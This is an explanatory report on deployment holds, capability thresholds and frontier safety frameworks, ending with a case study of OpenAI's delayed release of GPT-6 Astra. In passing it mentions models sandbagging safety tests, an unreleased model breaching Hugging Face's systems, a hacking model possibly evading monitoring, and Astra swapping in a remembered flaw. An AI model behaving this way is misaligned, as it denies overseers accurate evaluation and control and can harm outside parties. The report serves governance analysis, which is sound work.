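# Deployment holds and restricted interim access for AI models that cross a capability threshold

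## What is a deployment hold, and what are the alternatives to it?

A deployment hold is a decision to delay releasing an AI model, or widening access to it, until the model and its safeguards meet stated conditions. The developer usually makes this decision, but in 2026 the United States government sometimes did. Holds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The worry is that without adequate safeguards, such a model could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could do damage on its own initiative. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse, unauthorised actions by the model, or theft of the model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, software that screens requests and answers, identity checks on users, and tight security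 around the computers that store the model.

A developer can withhold the model from everyone, give access to a few vetted users, or switch off the model's riskiest abilities and sell it to everybody.

### Why a model can exist before its safeguards

Engineers train a frontier model, which is a very large network, on data and practice tasks rather than programming its abilities one by one, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. They can forecast its abilities only roughly. Anthropic (2023) relied on such a forecast in the first version of its safety rules. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a capability threshold. A year later, the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. It could not predict the margin with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied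 on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

Abilities can also improve quickly from one model to the next. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Such contests are easier than attacks on well-defended targets, so the jump in scores does not mean an equal jump in danger, but three months is a short time to design, build and test new protections.

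OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities, for instance by connecting it to new tools. To get closer to measuring the model's full ability, OpenAI tests at the highest settings and uses a version that almost never refuses. It also accounts for the possibility of "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

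Part of the delay comes from developers' choice to wait before selecting protections. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google reserves the right to pick specific protections only once a model reaches a dangerous level, reasoning that nobody can always foresee what a model beyond the current frontier will need. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published rules of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue instead that developers should specify protections beforehand because dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly. They found that most companies promise to develop protections without naming them. Waiting until the model exists may help a company choose more suitable safeguards, but it also makes a hold more likely.

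### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Developers publish their thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, in frontier safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues describe the logic as "if-then": if a measure of risk reaches a certain level, then a measure of protection must reach a matching level. They argue that developers should commit to pausing development or deployment if they cannot achieve that protection.

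A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The help must be "counterfactual", meaning that it goes beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021, such as web search.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

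According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. These definitions may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI was still applying the same cyber definition in September.

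Both thresholds are defined in words, but a test produces a number. Someone has to judge whether the score, together with what human experts saw the model do, amounts to "many" systems or "meaningful" help, and people can judge the same evidence differently.

### What can start a hold

The clearest trigger for a deployment hold is a finding that the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI made this finding about GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

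A developer may instead find that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The evidence then does not establish whether the model is dangerous, and the developer acts as though it might be. A developer can reach this finding early. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that OpenAI did so for Astra within days of the relevant tests, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

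This kind of doubt does not have to lead to a hold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. As models improve, more of them will probably be this hard to classify, and how a developer handles those cases will matter more than how it words the threshold.

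A developer can also act on a forecast that a model will cross a threshold soon. According to Axios, OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, Google's staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If the model is still far off, they may simply move the alert threshold. A forecast therefore tends to start work on safeguards first. It leads to a hold if the model is ready for release before the safeguards are.

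A company that acts on a forecast or on doubt will have more false alarms, which leave useful models idle for no reason. But if it waits for proof, people inside the company, and perhaps outside it, will meanwhile be using a model that may already have the ability.

### The range of options

Writers on AI policy have long treated release as a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argues that each involves a tradeoff between the risks of wide availability and the concentration of power in a few companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, on which Google's Flamingo is fully closed, Claude 4 is available through an API, and anyone can download Meta's Llama 4. These scales sort models mainly by the technical means of access, but a hold also depends on who the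 user is and what they may ask for.

| Option, strictest first | Who can use what |
|---|---|
| Stop development too | Nobody trains the model further, and staff use what exists only for tests under strict controls. |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff use the model, including for research and coding. |
| Outside testers only | Invited evaluators may examine the model, but not put it to work for themselves. |
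| Named organisations | Staff at companies or agencies on an approved list use the model, often for a set purpose. |
| Verified individuals | Any person who passes a check of identity and purpose uses the model. |
| General release with some abilities blocked | Any customer uses the model, but the developer blocks or reroutes requests in its most dangerous areas. |
| Full release | Any customer uses all the model's abilities, within the ordinary rules of use. |

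A full stop is a hold under which nobody outside the developer, except testers, may use the model, and it can take any of the three strictest forms. Restricted interim access is any limited use that the developer or government allows while general release is on hold. Vetted-user access is restricted interim access that depends on a check of who the users are, whether organisations or individuals, and what they want the model for. Capability gating means blocking use of the model in dangerous areas. General availability means release to any ordinary customer. In a staged rollout, the developer reaches general availability by releasing the model to successively larger groups, deciding before each step whether to continue.

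OpenAI stopped development in a limited way in 2026, when it paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Some people in the industry want much stronger restrictions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported a debate over whether to limit future frontier models to internal deployment (use by the developer itself) or stop training new ones altogether.

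OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that assess its models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. Testers may also get a model before its full capability assessment. Google allows itself to skip that assessment before a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

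Limiting access to named organisations became common in 2026. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). In September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026).

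A developer can combine these options for one model. It might give every customer the model with its cyber abilities blocked, and give vetted security staff the same model with fewer blocks. The hold then covers only certain abilities, so the model is partly released.

### What a developer can undo

Release happens in stages, some of which are easier for a developer to reverse than others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each.

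During internal use, the developer controls the computers, the accounts and the model, and can in principle shut everything down, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. In mid-2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, which had no outside users, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

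When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer keeps the model itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access" and says it lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a framework for making corrections after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists possible corrections, which range from restricting particular users, how often they may use the model or what they may use it for, to removing single features, to shutting the model down.

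Withdrawing a model after release is the most drastic of these options, and Anthropic showed in June 2026 that it can be done. It took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, it restored Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Withdrawal only stops future use, so a customer who has already obtained a working exploit still has it.

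Publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, removes even this much control. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can take down its own copy but can't delete the others. Users can also alter the model, and Google warns that they may be able to remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore counts publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, even if customers already use the model through its servers.

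Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that the thief gets them first. A hold therefore does little good if the developer cannot protect the weights, so frameworks set security requirements even for models that nobody outside the company may use yet.

### What any hold must settle

Whoever imposes a hold has to specify what triggers it and what it covers. The trigger may be proof that the model has crossed a threshold, doubt about whether it has that the developer cannot resolve, or a forecast that it will. The hold may cover the whole model or only certain abilities, and it may or may not extend to internal use and further training. For misuse risks, Google requires its deployment safeguards only before external release, so a finding of misuse risk need not interrupt work inside the company.

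The developer must also decide who may use the model in the meantime. In 2024, Anthropic planned to adjust safeguards for particular partners based on each partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. Both criteria require judgement, and both can fail. For example, an honest organisation can have a careless employee or a stolen password.

Last, somebody must have the authority to end the hold and must know what evidence would justify ending it. That evidence normally concerns residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Some developers also weigh marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other available models already create. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protections during the hold, the held model's marginal risk falls, even if its safeguards have not improved and its residual risk is unchanged.

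## What do developers' own rules require, and who inside the company decides?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. A panel of senior staff advises on the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's rules committed it to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Both companies can change their own rules.

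### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems.

OpenAI staff start with automated tests. OpenAI has chosen an indicative threshold for each test, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff write a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company.

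The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", in which experts might try to draw the dangerous ability out of the model or outside evaluators might run a laboratory study. The group considers all the evidence together, including how reliable the tests are, rather than relying on scores alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on the company's legal duties, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

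If the model has crossed the threshold, the group needs a Safeguards Report. The report sets out the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the safeguards against each one, evidence of how well those safeguards work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. If a model looks likely to cross the threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before the formal finding.

OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause harm by acting against their developer's intentions. For malicious users, its report can argue that nobody can get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. OpenAI calls the last argument "trust-based access". Evidence for it can include identity checks, established customer relationships, and close monitoring while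 the company widens access in steps.

Restricted interim access is therefore one way to satisfy OpenAI's release rule. The group assesses a particular deployment, so a proposal to give a model to fifty vetted security teams might pass even if a proposal to sell the same model to everyone would fail.

The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. The model waits while staff do any extra work, but OpenAI has no separate decision called a hold. The group is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so it should prefer a limited release to a full stop whenever that would be safe enough.

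### Who has the final say at OpenAI

The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the recommendation and can accept residual risk. It can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a release by withholding it. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms.

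That leaves only the board with power over the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". OpenAI does not define when a reversal is necessary or require the board to approve a release beforehand. If the board learnt of a mistake after the release, it could order the model withdrawn, but users might already have done harm with it.

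OpenAI employees can report suspected violations and can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. The company promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments. That promise covers only models it deploys, so it could hold a model back without announcing it.

These arrangements also depend on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

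### What High and Critical findings require

A High finding mostly restricts release and a Critical finding restricts development too, but what a High finding requires depends on the area.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Protect the model from theft; have misuse safeguards before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
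| Cybersecurity | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Protect the model from theft | The same halt |

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI adds an internal requirement for such models because one that can hack and work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

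A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires only security controls at that threshold, so reaching it need not delay a release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a sustained speed-up in which a jump between generations of models, such as from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

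For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires the company to specify safeguards and, separately, to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what the safeguards during development would be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that time, points this out, objects that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. That is a fair criticism of the release rule too, since the chief executive ultimately decides how much risk reduction is sufficient.

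### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak protections, the marginal risk of OpenAI's own model falls. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in such a case. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

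- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and that AI safety and security experts were divided over its new policy.

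The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards burden legitimate users and do little good if attackers can use another developer's model. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does so only partly, because OpenAI could go almost as low as the least careful developer and still comply. Also, if several companies each lower their safeguards a little, each may correctly judge that its own change adds little risk, even though the changes together add a lot.

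OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their protections. OpenAI does not apply the three conditions to this ordinary assessment, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

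### Is there a newer version?

Version 2 still appeared to be the latest published version in early December 2026, although OpenAI had announced a rewrite in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company thought the document, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI changed some of its practices before finishing the new text. It now requires automated monitoring during reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor samples every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin puts the extra computing required at about 20%. In its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said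 that it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that its new approach would go beyond the current framework. In September it was working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before a frontier training run continues. The replacement will therefore probably cover training and internal use much more fully than version 2 does.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but it had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026. It applied the existing definitions and described the safeguards it considered necessary in a post about that one model.

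OpenAI (2026) published the newer Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets laws in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision.

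### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. ASL-3, for example, includes software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, could approve interim measures. These could be faster or simpler to introduce than the missing safeguards, but had to give the same level of assurance. The policy's examples for a deployed model were blocking its responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular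 subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, the company could keep the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two executives had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model of similar or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these steps only rarely, because interim measures would usually be available.

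Anthropic's old policy also provided for restricted access, but only if interim measures gave the "same level of assurance" as the permanent safeguards. Anthropic could not accept more risk in the meantime merely because those safeguards were late.

The policy also had an exception for competition. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis of the later rewrite. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the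 risk. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to pause as unconditional.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The main justification was that no developer can keep the overall risk low by acting alone. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and others did not, less careful developers could take the lead. Anthropic would then lose influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

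Anthropic also described how its original plan had gone wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence and persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

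Government action had also been slow, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have kept its promises by making the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose. Another reason it gave was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were burdensome.

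The collective-action argument depends on Anthropic believing that staying at the frontier lets it reduce risk by more than its own models add. Anthropic may be right, but this is uncertain, and its competitors can believe the same about themselves. If they all act on that belief, none of them stops.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

The largest changes concern safeguards that Anthropic does not yet have.

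| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures that give equal assurance; failing that, withdraw the model and pause training | No commitment to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do |
| Theft of weights by states | A stricter security standard for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
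| Automated AI research | A written case, at the lower of two thresholds, that risks are acceptable | A single, higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues its published safety goals |

Anthropic removed the lower threshold for automated research two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. A model crosses the new threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" about safety at that point, but it does not promise to provide one if other developers do not.

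Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. As a result, finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking does not by itself trigger any particular safeguard. OpenAI would have to treat the same finding as High or Critical.

In place of the old commitments, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals. It also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover all its publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which does not require board approval.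 Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic revised the policy three times over about the next three months but did not restore the commitment to pause. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, and that the research threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it. Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the procedure for updating risk information about individual models between reports.

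### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, and they still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk while justifying deployment would have the same effect.

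They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes companies cannot solve the problem individually, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Much of the new system relies on Anthropic setting its own goals and grading its own progress.

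Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably as they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant losing its position in safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about real constraints is better than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice. They were also less worried than others about losing the commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions, which no other frontier company did in a structured way, and they note that Anthropic did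 not weaken any existing safeguard.

Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but version 3.0 gives employees and trustees less to cite when a safeguard is missing. Version 2.2 had a written rule for that case, whereas version 3.0 often has only a recommendation or a goal. Anthropic can still hold a model back, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, but such a hold now depends much more on what its leaders decide at the time.

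### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

Early frontier safety frameworks normally included commitments to stop. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

Google DeepMind's rule is closest to OpenAI's rule for its High level. Under the 2025 edition of DeepMind's framework, a model that reached a critical capability level for misuse could go on general release only after a company governance body judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Several internal councils could make that judgment, including one devoted to the safety of highly capable AI. The 2026 edition still ties these safeguards to external release.

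Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, had a more explicit rule against release. Meta classed a model as high risk if it would significantly help someone carry out one of Meta's defined catastrophic scenarios but would not be enough to make the scenario possible. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to the core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a few experts. The decision before release was especially important because Meta published the weights of many of its models at the time.

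Amazon also published its framework in February 2025. The company committed not to deploy a model that exceeded a critical capability threshold unless it had appropriate safeguards. Staff who found that a model had crossed a threshold had to report it to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders had to approve the safeguards before deployment. Amazon had no equivalent of Meta's rule on stopping development.

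At Meta, Google and Amazon, executives or internal committees decide whether safeguards are good enough. The companies' rules differ more in what happens before release. Meta was prepared to stop development, while Google and Amazon concentrated on deployment.

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Commitments to stop were among the weakest areas, because companies almost universally failed to specify a capability threshold at which they would pause development. They also generally did not put a number on how much risk they would tolerate. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite, so the scores do not reflect the loss of its commitment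 to pause.

### Checks from outside the company

OpenAI involves outsiders mainly at its own discretion. If it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for opinions, which become part of the evidence, but outsiders do not vote on the decision.

Anthropic has a third party check each year whether it has followed its main procedures. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. A "highly capable" model is one that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could threaten international security or the balance of power. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request a review, so Anthropic's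 management no longer has sole control over when one takes place.

In February 2026 Anthropic stated that its models did not yet require an outside review, though it was already running pilots. Reviewers are to see the report with few or no redactions and publicly assess the company's reasoning and decisions. Anthropic considers broader outside review unfeasible for now because no well-established organisations exist to carry it out. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create such organisations, for example by committing to work with them.

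## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have Critical cyber capability. In the meantime, it paused part of its training and internal research, strengthened its safeguards, and concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. It then offered the model to paying customers but kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. This was the first time OpenAI had to apply its rules for a Critical model. It is hard to say whether the company followed them, because the key rule is loosely worded.

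### From 7 August to 3 September

After several days of internal tests showed large gains in coding and hacking, OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity. OpenAI promised heavier testing of Astra's safeguards and tighter security, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the tighter rules. The delay appears to have been the company's own decision. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

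OpenAI was already slowing its research for another reason. In July, models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company was rebuilding the security around its research. In the week of the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Altman's remark was more general, and OpenAI later reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. Anthropic,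 by contrast, had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

### The evidence behind the Critical finding

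In its first announcement, OpenAI mentioned internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no results. It published some results on 1 September and many more in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how close the model comes to running code of its choice on the target. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from memory and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's best success rate on this version was 31.5%, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

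Tests on known flaws give only indirect evidence, because the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones (zero-days). Another internal test gave more direct evidence, using 22 challenges built around software similar to what OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one.

The most direct evidence came from two long trials against real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could only supervise for safety and check the results, whereas in most research of this kind a person tells the model where to look and steers it away from dead ends. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build they had supplied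 lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

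This is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but it does not quite match the definition. The threshold requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's experts described two. Irregular's results add more systems, but not the best-defended ones. A stricter reader could have kept the finding at "cannot rule out". OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but by then it also considered its safeguards ready, so the finding no longer delayed the release.

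### What stopped and what continued

The hold kept ordinary customers from using Astra before 3 September, but OpenAI stopped only some of the work inside the company.

| Activity | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Release outside the company | Delayed it | Began on 3 September, with advanced cyber work still restricted |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
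| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held it back for longer | Restarted on 28 August |
| Smaller experimental training runs | Held some back | Some were still on hold on 1 September |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Paused it | Each job could resume once it met the standard |
| Astra training and tests that met the standard | Let them continue | Continued throughout |
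| Safety and alignment research | Put it first in line for the more secure systems | Could resume ahead of other paused work |

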